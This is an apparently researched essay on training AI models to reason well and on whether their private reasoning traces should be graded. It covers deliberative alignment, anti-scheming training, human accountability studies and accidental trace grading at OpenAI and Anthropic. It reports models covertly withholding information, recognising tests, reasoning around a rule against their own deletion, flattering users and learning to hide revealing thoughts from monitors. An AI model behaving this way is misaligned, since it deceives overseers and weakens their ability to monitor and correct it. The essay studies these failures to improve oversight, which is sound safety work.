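Kutasov and colleagues switched off Claude's private thinking for these datasets, so the examples contained no reasoning traces. By "reasoning" they mean the explanation that a user can read. The experiment is therefore evidence about visible deliberation in final answers, and it doesn't show what would happen if a model imitated good private traces.

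Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. Another possibility is that it changes what kind of character the model takes itself to be. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. When Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories about AI characters to a collection of other documents, misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories narrated the characters' thoughts, and many were simply about difficult conversations. They were designed to model good reasoning and healthy psychology, but Kutasov and colleagues concede that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have reduced misbehaviour as much.

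### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI had already trained models to imitate reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which Melody Guan and colleagues developed for the company's o-series of reasoning models. It starts with a model trained to be helpful but not yet to be safe:

1. Developers put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in the prompt, and the model writes a trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
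2. A judge with access to the policy selects good examples.
3. Developers delete the policy from the prompts and train the model to imitate both the traces and the answers, so it has to recall the policy by itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, the same judge scores the model's new responses.

BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, explains that the judge sees only the answers in the last step of training because penalising bad thoughts could teach a model to hide them. The model therefore learns how to deliberate from examples, and its reward depends on its final answer.

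In OpenAI's example, a user asks in code how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. In its trace, o1 decodes the message, cites the policy against helping people break the law and identifies the code as a probable trick. It then refuses. Compared with GPT-4o and models from other companies, o1 was better at refusing malicious requests without refusing more harmless ones. A model that had simply become more cautious would have done worse on the harmless requests. But o1 differs from those models in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from imitating the traces.

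Other experiments support the idea that models can learn from examples of deliberation, but cast doubt on whether the reasoning has to be elaborate. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that models trained to reason from safety guidelines resisted unfamiliar attacks better than models trained only on refusals. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a comparison of training examples in which simple reasoning improved safety about as much as more elaborate reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that parts of a reasoning trace could look deliberative while the model remained strongly biased toward its initial decision.

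A year later, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research applied the method to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. They counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. According to The Decoder, a news site, the rate fell from about 13% to 0.4%. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) is cautious about this result because models increasingly recognised that they were being tested.

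The improvement could also wear off. When the researchers then trained a model for performance alone, deceptive actions increased again and the model referred to the policy less often. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their gains lasted through reinforcement learning, but their training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. Good habits learned from examples probably last longer if later rewards don't conflict with them.

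### Rules and the reasons for them

Safety policies make imitation easier because they spell out what the right answer depends on. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi compares the method to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations. This helps if the manual is right and the person shares its aims. He worries that models will learn to avoid technically breaking rules without learning what the rules are for. The method is also limited for advice, because no manual covers whether the daughter should move her father in.

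Explaining the values behind rules may help a model handle cases the rules don't cover. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues in which two identical models read different explanations for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One model read documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other read documents that attributed them to affordability. Both models then learned the preferences themselves. Afterwards, the first leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred affordable options in art and fashion.

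This experiment tests the effect of reasons better than the honeypot experiments did, because the examples of behaviour were the same and only the explanation differed. The models clearly learned more than how to talk about cheese. But they adopted whichever explanation the researchers supplied, so the experiment shows that reasons can direct behaviour, but not whether a model can tell good reasons from bad ones.

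Li and colleagues also tried explanatory documents on dilemmas like those at Anthropic, using two open models.

| Model | Before training | Deliberative alignment | Explanatory documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |

Imitating traces helped Qwen2.5-32B little, possibly because, unlike Qwen3-32B, it was not built to reason at length. With rules alone, models sometimes reasoned their way around them, for instance by describing their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was supposed to prevent. A lenient judge might well give such a model credit for considering the rule and applying it to the case. Li and colleagues have not tested whether the benefit of explanations persists after reinforcement learning.

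OpenAI has since moved in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change by arguing that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new training methods to teach the five values and will publish results later.

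### Good habits in wrong answers

If examples teach a way of reasoning, they might be useful even when their conclusions are wrong. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

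Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning on the game. Both began with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%. Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that failed, which Llama mostly didn't do. They therefore gave Llama examples of these habits, and of setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target, before the reinforcement learning.

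| Examples given to Llama before reinforcement learning | Result on Countdown |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as real reasoning | About 30–35% |
| All four habits, mostly with correct solutions | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| All four habits, only wrong solutions | As good as with correct solutions |

The result with placeholder text rules out the possibility that Llama only needed room to write. The result with wrong solutions is more surprising, and suggests that the habits mattered more than the answers. Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on general mathematical texts, rewritten to keep either many of these habits or hardly any. Only the texts with many habits brought it up to Qwen's level, so the effect doesn't require examples from the game itself.

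This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that later checks rarely change the answer to a mathematics problem. But Countdown is unusual because players succeed largely by trying combinations and abandoning those that fail, and simple arithmetic shows at once whether an attempt has failed. In a family decision, there is no comparably clear sign that a line of thought has failed.

Unlike imitation, the reinforcement learning could also select habits by whether they led to correct answers. When a model had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, which helped in this game, and weakened the other two. A model trained on well-reasoned advice with bad recommendations would learn the recommendations too, and there would be no answer key to correct them afterwards.

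Qwen's training shows that visible signs of deliberation can be misleading. At first, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it stopped commenting and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still searching, but a judge that counted explicit checks would have rated it as less careful than before.

### Imitation compared with reward

In supervised fine-tuning, the text is fixed. For a question *x* and an example answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the loss

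$$L=-\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

where *π* is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the example. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training increases their average reward:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$$

Training a model to maximise *J* rewards any sentence the judge overrates, and the model can try thousands of variations, whereas training it to minimise *L* rewards such a sentence only if it appears in the examples. This probably helps explain why, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, imitating the answer that scored best of six on a rubric was so much safer than training on rubric scores.

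Imitation doesn't remove the problem if a judge chooses the examples. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies to the daughter include a sentence calling her father's dignity the most important consideration, whatever they recommend, and that the judge always prefers such replies. If the judge chooses the best of six replies, the chance that it contains the sentence is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A model that imitates the chosen replies will then write the sentence about half the time. The damage is limited if the developer stops there, but sampling six replies from the new model and repeating the process raises the share to about 98%. Several rounds of selection can therefore do much the same harm as a reward.

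The loss also counts every word of an example, whether or not it matters to the conclusion. The answer about the power grid opens by calling the question "a genuinely difficult problem", which would fit thousands of other questions, while its point about the approval process fits only this one. A model can learn to repeat the phrase far more easily than it can learn to notice such a point, so it may sound like a good adviser before it becomes one. BlueDot raises a related objection to deliberative alignment: if a trace doesn't show how a model reached its conclusion, training another model to copy it may not teach the reasoning that worked.

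Kutasov and colleagues mostly used imitation because it let them try many datasets quickly. They say they have also used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with "appropriately aligned rewards" and "similar effects", but they give no figures and don't specify whether the reward covered the explanation or only the conduct. Their claim is therefore weak evidence that a reward for deliberation would work as well as their examples did.

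Their method also involved a search, which the researchers did themselves by comparing many versions of the data. They used the honeypots to see which versions worked and the broader assessment to check that the gains weren't confined to those tests. A developer who wanted to improve advice to people like the daughter would have no such measure for choosing between datasets, and the trained model would copy whatever standard of good advice was used to rewrite the answers, whether a person or a model rewrote them.

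## Do people judge better when they must show their reasoning?

Psychologists have long studied a human counterpart of rewarding deliberation by telling participants that someone will judge their decisions and varying what the judgment depends on. Under process accountability, people answer for how they decide, so they aren't blamed for bad luck. Under outcome accountability, they answer only for results. If a social worker advised the daughter, a supervisor who judged the advice by reading the case notes would impose process accountability, and one who judged it by counting the father's accidents over the next year would impose outcome accountability. Most real systems combine the two, according to the handbook chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2015).

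### When accountability helps

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), whose participants judged other people's attitudes, argued that outcome accountability adds pressure without guidance, like shouting "get a hit" to a batter. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, list that study among several in which outcome accountability made thinking or decisions worse. They also note that most of these studies used single sessions and stable tasks, where good practice fairly reliably gives good results.

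In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when the audience:

- has views that they don't know
- wants accuracy
- cares about how they decide, rather than about a particular conclusion
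- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

When people must justify their judgments to an informed audience whose views they can't guess, they prepare for objections from any side. In experiments with such audiences, accountability has reduced overconfidence and the influence of first impressions.

The benefit also depends on the task. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, report three studies in which process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when each piece of information counted separately, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on another. The daughter's question is of this harder kind, because the time of the incidents matters only in combination with her office hours. Another study, *Justifying the judgment process affects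 neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no benefit.

### Forecasters graded on their reasoning

Chang and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants. They randomly assigned people to be judged on their reasoning, on their accuracy, or equally on both. Participants estimated the probability of up to 137 events, such as North Korea testing a missile by a certain date, and could explain their estimates in writing. All three groups had the same 90 minutes of training in good forecasting habits.

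The grade for reasoning had a stronger basis than most rubrics. Half of it measured behaviour that had predicted accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, about eleven trained forecasters rated each explanation on its use of the training and on how useful it was for their own estimates.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

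$$B=\sum_k(f_k-o_k)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability that a forecaster gives to each possible answer, and *o* is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. If there are two possible answers, a forecaster who gives 75% to the correct one scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

| Forecasters judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation after which the reader changed a forecast |
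|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The forecasters judged on reasoning wrote the most persuasive explanations but made the least accurate forecasts. The accuracy gap between them and the forecasters judged on accuracy was small (Cohen's *d* of 0.23, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium), but it grew during the tournament. The gap was less clear for individual forecasters than for group averages, and it was not significant on one of two measures.

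The extra persuasiveness was not harmful. Readers who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85% of the time, and their average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. Grading the reasoning therefore helped people share what they knew.

Differences in feedback may explain part of the result. People judged on accuracy received scores about three times a month. Those judged on reasoning learned how each question turned out, but saw their detailed accuracy scores only after the tournament.

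For advice, comparing process accountability with no accountability would be more useful, since nobody can score the daughter's adviser on accuracy. Judging people on their reasoning may well be better than not judging them at all, though the tournament offers only a rough comparison. A group with no accountability scored 0.411, much worse than the 0.330 of those judged on reasoning, but Chang and colleagues had recruited the unaccountable group differently and given it neither training nor feedback.

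### A good sign and a bad target

Good reasoning shows in what people write. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to score tens of thousands of explanations from forecasting tournaments. One measure was the use of comparison classes, meaning references to how often similar things have happened. On a question about North Korean missiles, for instance, one forecaster speculated about the leader's need for attention, while another noted that the last comparable launch had been in 2017. Another measure was dialectical complexity, or how far a text deals with conflicting points of view.

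| Feature of the explanations | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 tournament | Correlation with accuracy, 2010–2015 tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

These correlations are modest. Even at 0.32, comparison classes account for only about 10% of the differences in accuracy. Hedging was an unreliable sign of accuracy, which is a reason for caution about rewarding a model for it. The 2019 figures are better evidence on unrewarded writing, because about a quarter of the yearly records behind the last column come from forecasters graded at least partly on their reasoning.

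Data from those graded forecasters can show what happens to a sign of accuracy when people are rewarded for displaying it. Forecasters who wrote longer explanations also tended to be more accurate in both sets of tournaments. The next table shows the final year of the earlier set, when Chang and colleagues ran their experiment. Accuracy is in standard deviations above the average for each question.

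| Forecasters judged on | Accuracy, working alone | Words, working alone | Accuracy, in teams | Words, in teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.01 | 46 | 0.21 | 54 |
| Both | 0.09 | 58 | 0.22 | 68 |
| Reasoning | 0.00 | 62 | 0.18 | 73 |

People judged only on their reasoning wrote about 35% more than those judged on accuracy, but their forecasts were no better. In a regression across all four years, Karvetski and colleagues estimate that process accountability (judging people on their reasoning) added 21 words and improved accuracy by 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the benefit of training. This small gain may come from people judged on both reasoning and accuracy, whom the regression appears to include.

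Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in participants' own reports. In every group, forecasters who said they used the recommended habits were more accurate, but the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate.

The likely reason is that skill and curiosity produce both the visible habit and the accurate forecast. A forecaster who looks up past missile launches because she wants the right number will probably do other useful things that don't appear in her written reasoning, while someone who mentions past launches to earn points may do nothing else. How easily people can fake a sign also matters. Forecasters could tick a box to say they had considered a comparison class. Ticking the box had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for comparison classes that the software detected in the text.

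In the four-year data, training in these habits was associated with better forecasts, so people may benefit from learning a habit even when they don't benefit from being graded on showing it.

### Giving weight to everything

Accountability can also make people use information that they should ignore. In *Accountability* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict another student's grade average. Some learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned details such as that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months. At least 80% of a separate group had already judged each of these details useless for the prediction. Half of the students expected to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview, and the rest were promised confidentiality.

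The table shows how far the predictions were from 3.0, the average grade. A larger number means a student relied more on Robert's hours of study.

| Students | Study hours only | With irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Promised confidentiality | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Expecting an interview | 0.62 | 0.11 |

Psychologists call this weakening of good evidence by irrelevant details the dilution effect. It cut the predictions by 45% among students who were promised confidentiality and by 82% among those who expected an interview. Caution doesn't explain the larger drop, since students who expected an interview made no more moderate predictions than the others when they knew only the study hours. When the extra details were relevant, such as Robert's enjoyment of intellectual activities, they made more extreme predictions than the others. Expecting an interview evidently made students use more of the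 information without making them better at telling which details were relevant. For example, one student decided that Robert's short relationships showed emotional instability, which would hurt his grades.

Students who expected an interview also wrote analyses of the irrelevant details that scored higher for complexity, on a scale closely related to the one that predicted accuracy among forecasters. So complex thinking can be part of the error in some tasks, even if it is a sign of good judgment in others.

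Each number in the table comes from only 20 students. Robert was also fictional, so nobody could check the predictions, and students may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't supply useless facts. A second scenario, about a psychotherapy patient, gave similar results. But *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) notes that in earlier studies of auditors, accountability did not change the size of the dilution effect. This may be because auditors are already used to justifying their work.

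An adviser who expects to defend "not yet" to the daughter might similarly treat her son's age or her brother's distance as significant. A rubric that gives a point for each relative mentioned would reward this.

### Writing for a known reader

*Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises Tetlock's findings that accountable people shift their decisions towards their audience's view when they know it, but think more carefully when they don't. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who know the audience's views and have not yet committed themselves will take the easy route of saying what it will accept.

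People who must justify a decision can adapt how they reason, as well as what they conclude, to suit their audience. *Do the Right Thing*, which describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, notes that an advertising agency's research staff tend to have supervisors who like numbers, while its creative staff tend to have supervisors who value empathy and personal judgment. Having to justify a decision can push each group further towards the method its supervisors prefer. Grading people's reasoning could therefore teach them which kind of reasoning the grader likes, even if that preference has nothing to do with the problem.

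### Reasons that change the choice

Writing down reasons can affect a choice even when nobody will read them. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed 43 students five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, knowing they would not have to hand in their answers. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then took a poster home.

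Among students who had not analysed their reasons, 95% chose a painting rather than a humorous poster, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters, by about half a standard deviation. Wilson and colleagues think these students found it easier to explain what they liked about the humorous posters, adopted the preference their explanations implied, and later returned to their original preference. The effects seemed weaker among students who had taken more art courses, though the sample was too small to establish this.

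In an experiment in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), students rated strawberry jams. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, their ratings correlated with experts' rankings at 0.55, but at only 0.11 when they had first written down their reasons. The article also cautions that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, which may have confused their memories.

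No direct replication of the poster experiment seems to have been published, so its result is best treated as tentative. A bolder claim, that people make complex decisions better when distracted than when deliberating, has repeatedly failed in experiments. In one with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they had spent the time before deciding. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* also found no benefit from distraction. These failures count against any general advice to think less, but they don't refute the poster study, which compared writing reasons with not writing them.

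The daughter's decision is also partly like buying a can opener rather than choosing a painting, because her father's safety at lunchtime is an easy reason to state. Wilson and colleagues expect that giving reasons does little harm when the real reasons for a preference are easy to state. But the father's attachment to his home may be harder to put into words, and an adviser who must list reasons could give it too little weight.

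### Where the comparison with models fails

People adapt to an audience by anticipating its reaction, but a model in training doesn't have to, because the algorithm makes whatever the judge scored highly more likely. People thought most carefully when they didn't know their audience's views, and training undermines this condition. Even if the judge's preferences are unknown at the start, thousands of scored replies gradually build them into the model. Randomly removing scoring criteria, as in rubric dropout, makes the judge less predictable but doesn't change its general preferences.

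Models in training are also scored far more often than people. Forecasters judged on their reasoning got about one process score a month, and they still found out whether their predictions came true. Many presumably wanted to be right however they were graded. A model rewarded only for deliberation gets no comparable correction. The forecasters wrote about a third more, whereas the medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ended up writing nearly four times as much. The comparison is loose because the tasks and incentives were different, but it suggests that training can change a model's habits much more than grading changes a person's.

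Training may also lead a model to use a rewarded style in every conversation, whereas a person who learns to please one supervisor can behave differently with someone else. But a good reward could improve how a model weighs evidence far more than a month's feedback improves a forecaster. The human experiments can't show which of these changes a given reward will produce, so researchers have to test the model itself, for instance with changed versions of the daughter's message.

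## Should the private reasoning trace be graded at all?

Researchers can read a model's reasoning trace to learn why it gave certain advice, but grading the trace can change what the trace contains. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep traces out of the scores that train their models, and both have sometimes failed.

### The argument against grading

Developers read traces to catch misbehaviour, usually by having a second model, the monitor, check them for signs of cheating, deception or flattery. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of such monitoring ("chain of thought" is another name for the trace). In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

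Whether a trace stays informative depends on what training rewards. If *y* is the answer, *c* is the trace and *λ* is the weight of the trace's grade, the reward is

$$r=r_{\text{answer}}(y)+\lambda\,r_{\text{trace}}(c)$$

When *λ* is 0, a sentence in the trace can raise the reward only by leading to a better-scoring answer, so training favours reasoning that does this. OpenAI compares an ungraded trace to a private space where the model can think without punishment. When *λ* is above 0, a sentence can also raise the reward by earning a higher grade from the judge, even if it doesn't improve the answer.

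Suppose the trace on the daughter's question contains the remark "she seems to want a yes, so I'll say yes". A judge of deliberation would penalize that. The model would score higher if it stopped deferring to her tone, but also if it kept deferring and left out the remark. In the second case, the advice would be as bad as before, and a monitor would no longer have the remark that explained why.

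Experiments, including those in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), have shown that models can learn to leave revealing thoughts out of graded traces. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring reasoning traces promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

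The trace may be less worth protecting from grading when a model gives advice. Scores were very low on Scruples, an OpenAI test of whether a monitor can detect sycophancy from a model's reasoning. An ungraded trace is therefore weak evidence that an assistant isn't flattering the daughter, and a trace from a model rewarded for sounding impartial would be weaker still.

### Accidental grading

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview listed two exceptions to the company's policy of not training against any monitoring of traces. Some of the example transcripts had passed through filters that had access to traces. A technical error had also given reward code access to traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). These episodes involved computer use, office work and some science and engineering problems.

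In some of them, the code that saw the traces included preference models, which predict what people would like. So general quality scores, not only narrow checks, may have influenced how the model reasoned. Anthropic doesn't know whether the effect was significant. In one test, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase. This suggests that the wording carried no hidden meaning, at least in mathematics, but the test can't show what the model left out of its reasoning trace.

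*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists two earlier errors of the same kind. The table also includes the OpenAI model for which a figure is public.

| Model | Episodes in which the reward could depend on the trace | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Share not given | Unclear priorities at Anthropic |
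| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview (also Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) | About 8% | Another technical error |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Accidental access for some graders |

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught the largest error by reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes expose the trace, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one such episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The same check would have less than a 1% chance of catching the error that affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. Developers can also search for such errors automatically by altering traces and checking whether the reward changes.

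In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its traces out of training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the traces of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It found this only after building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training. Outsiders evidently can't tell from a company's stated policy whether its traces were graded.

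### What OpenAI's checks can rule out

OpenAI investigated and concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood saw an early draft, and OpenAI added information in response to its questions. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, which rests on two findings:

- **The graders' scores.** Being able to read the trace had no easily measurable effect on the scores that graders gave.
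- **The models' traces.** OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can infer what a model is doing, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

These findings make a large effect unlikely, but both checks could have missed a small one. Redwood Research points out that two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time even if neither can read the trace. With that much disagreement, OpenAI could not have noticed if reading the trace changed 1% of the scores.

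Redwood gives an example of a small effect that could matter. Suppose 0.1% of the graded traces mention a wish for power, and the grader lowers the score only for those. Graders read traces in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, so the affected share of all episodes would be

$$0.015\times0.001=0.000015$$

or about one in 67,000. (Redwood's figure is ten times as high, apparently through a slip.) That sounds negligible, but Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and this share of it would be 150 million. Over that much training, the model might learn to stop mentioning such wishes while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same.

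OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a trace. In all but one of these experiments, the grading affected more samples than it had in any of the released models. It still did not change the features the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for those features, but expects that others could change at different speeds. For example, a rare admission might disappear more quickly or more slowly than the tone changes.

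Redwood's reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused about the released models, and that there is about a 3% chance that grading taught the models to suppress signs of dangerous goals. Both figures are one person's judgments rather than measurements. Much also depends on trusting OpenAI, which keeps the scale of its training secret, and the reviewer concedes that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting.

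In advice, the motive to watch for is usually flattery. It is presumably much more common than talk of power, so its disappearance from traces should be easier to notice. But if monitors rarely detect flattery in the first place, as the Scruples result suggests, the score cannot fall much.

### The case for grading

A rubric that rewards deliberation differs from a monitor that punishes bad thoughts, because the easiest way for a model to gain points is to add text, not to hide anything. For example, a model can satisfy "Considers the father's wishes" and still write that the daughter seems to want a yes. The trace may become longer and harder to read, but revealing remarks like this can stay in it. The model does have a reason to hide them if the rubric penalises poor motives, or if the judge gives one overall mark and lowers it because of such remarks.

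The accidents also suggest that a little grading does little visible harm, but they can't show that a rubric for traces would be safe, because deliberate grading would be a much stronger influence. A developer who graded every trace would expose 67 times as large a share of traces to graders as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 12 times as large a share as in the largest Anthropic incident. The judge's score would also depend on the trace by design, whereas OpenAI's graders seem to have mostly ignored it.

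Training can change reasoning traces even when they aren't graded. In two of the three settings in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, monitors became much less accurate even when the reward depended only on the task, and adding a reward from the monitor reduced their accuracy further. OpenAI, by contrast, found that monitoring did not get materially worse in two of its large training runs, and that it improved early on. It acknowledges that two runs are few and that much larger ones could turn out differently.

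A trace can change in several ways without being graded. OpenAI mentions length limits, which encourage models to write down less of their reasoning. A model may also carry habits from its answers into its trace. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that this has affected Claude's traces more than the accidents did, because Claude doesn't strongly separate the two. Traces can also change through imitation, since Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, in a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

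Traces are becoming less useful to monitors in any case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives weak evidence of the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend in the institute's own testing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue, partly because better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

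Traces still give monitors more information than answers do, so it seems premature to conclude that there is little left to protect and start grading them. But the trend weakens any policy that relies on ungraded traces alone, and Redwood Research thinks activists or company staff would be making a mistake if they focused too much on banning this kind of training.

### What the daughter gains and loses

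If a developer grades only the explanation shown to the user, the user can at least check the text being graded. If the explanation says the daughter's father would still be alone at lunchtime, she knows whether that is true. The trace also remains more useful to monitors than if it were graded directly. But the daughter may get a polished justification that had no influence on the recommendation, or the padding that spoiled the medical answers. Explanations to users also seem less candid than traces. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their own behaviour, monitors gained less from the new answers alone than from the answers and new traces together.

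Developers can also grade traces to evaluate a model without using the grades in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released data and code for measuring how informative traces are. An evaluation of advice could look for replies that contradict their own traces. Grading alone doesn't improve the advice the daughter gets, so she benefits only if somebody acts on the findings.

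Using trace scores carelessly would bring back the problem with rewarding them. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best trace scores has selected for those scores, even though no reward contained them. Anthropic acknowledges that frequent adjustment against an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on it. When its monitoring reveals a fault, the company builds a separate test that reproduces the fault, then trains on data that resembles neither the test nor the original cases. If a model flatters users who ask for family advice, a developer might train it on disputes at work, test it on questions about money, and return to the family cases only for a final check.

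For advice, it currently seems most sensible to grade the explanation and use the trace only for evaluation. Nobody has shown that rewarding the trace alone improves advice, and any loss of honesty would be hard to notice. This approach does give up any improvement that grading the trace might have brought.

Developers who do want to grade traces could add a separate check on honesty. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces for being informative about the model's own output, measured as mutual information. With *C* for the trace and *A* for the output, the standard definition is

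$$I(C;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid C)$$

where *H* is uncertainty in bits. Suppose the model's two possible recommendations to the daughter are equally likely before anyone reads the trace, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the trace always leaves one of them 90% likely, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the trace supplies 0.53 bits.

This reward needs no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose traces had become less informative in different ways, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not degraded, and it made those traces more relevant to the final answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* likewise reports that a reward based on mutual information kept traces informative and prevented reward hacking.

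The daughter would gain an assistant whose recommendation follows more closely from its reasoning, which makes bad advice easier for a monitor to catch. But a trace can predict the recommendation perfectly without giving the real reason for it. A model might write "I'll recommend waiting, because of the lunchtime problem" when it chose that advice because cautious answers had scored well. The reward also includes no grade for deliberation, so it is unclear whether it could offset the pressure to please a judge who gives one. If it couldn't, the daughter's advice would come with a trace that looked both thoughtful and honest, and the developer would have less reason to doubt it.
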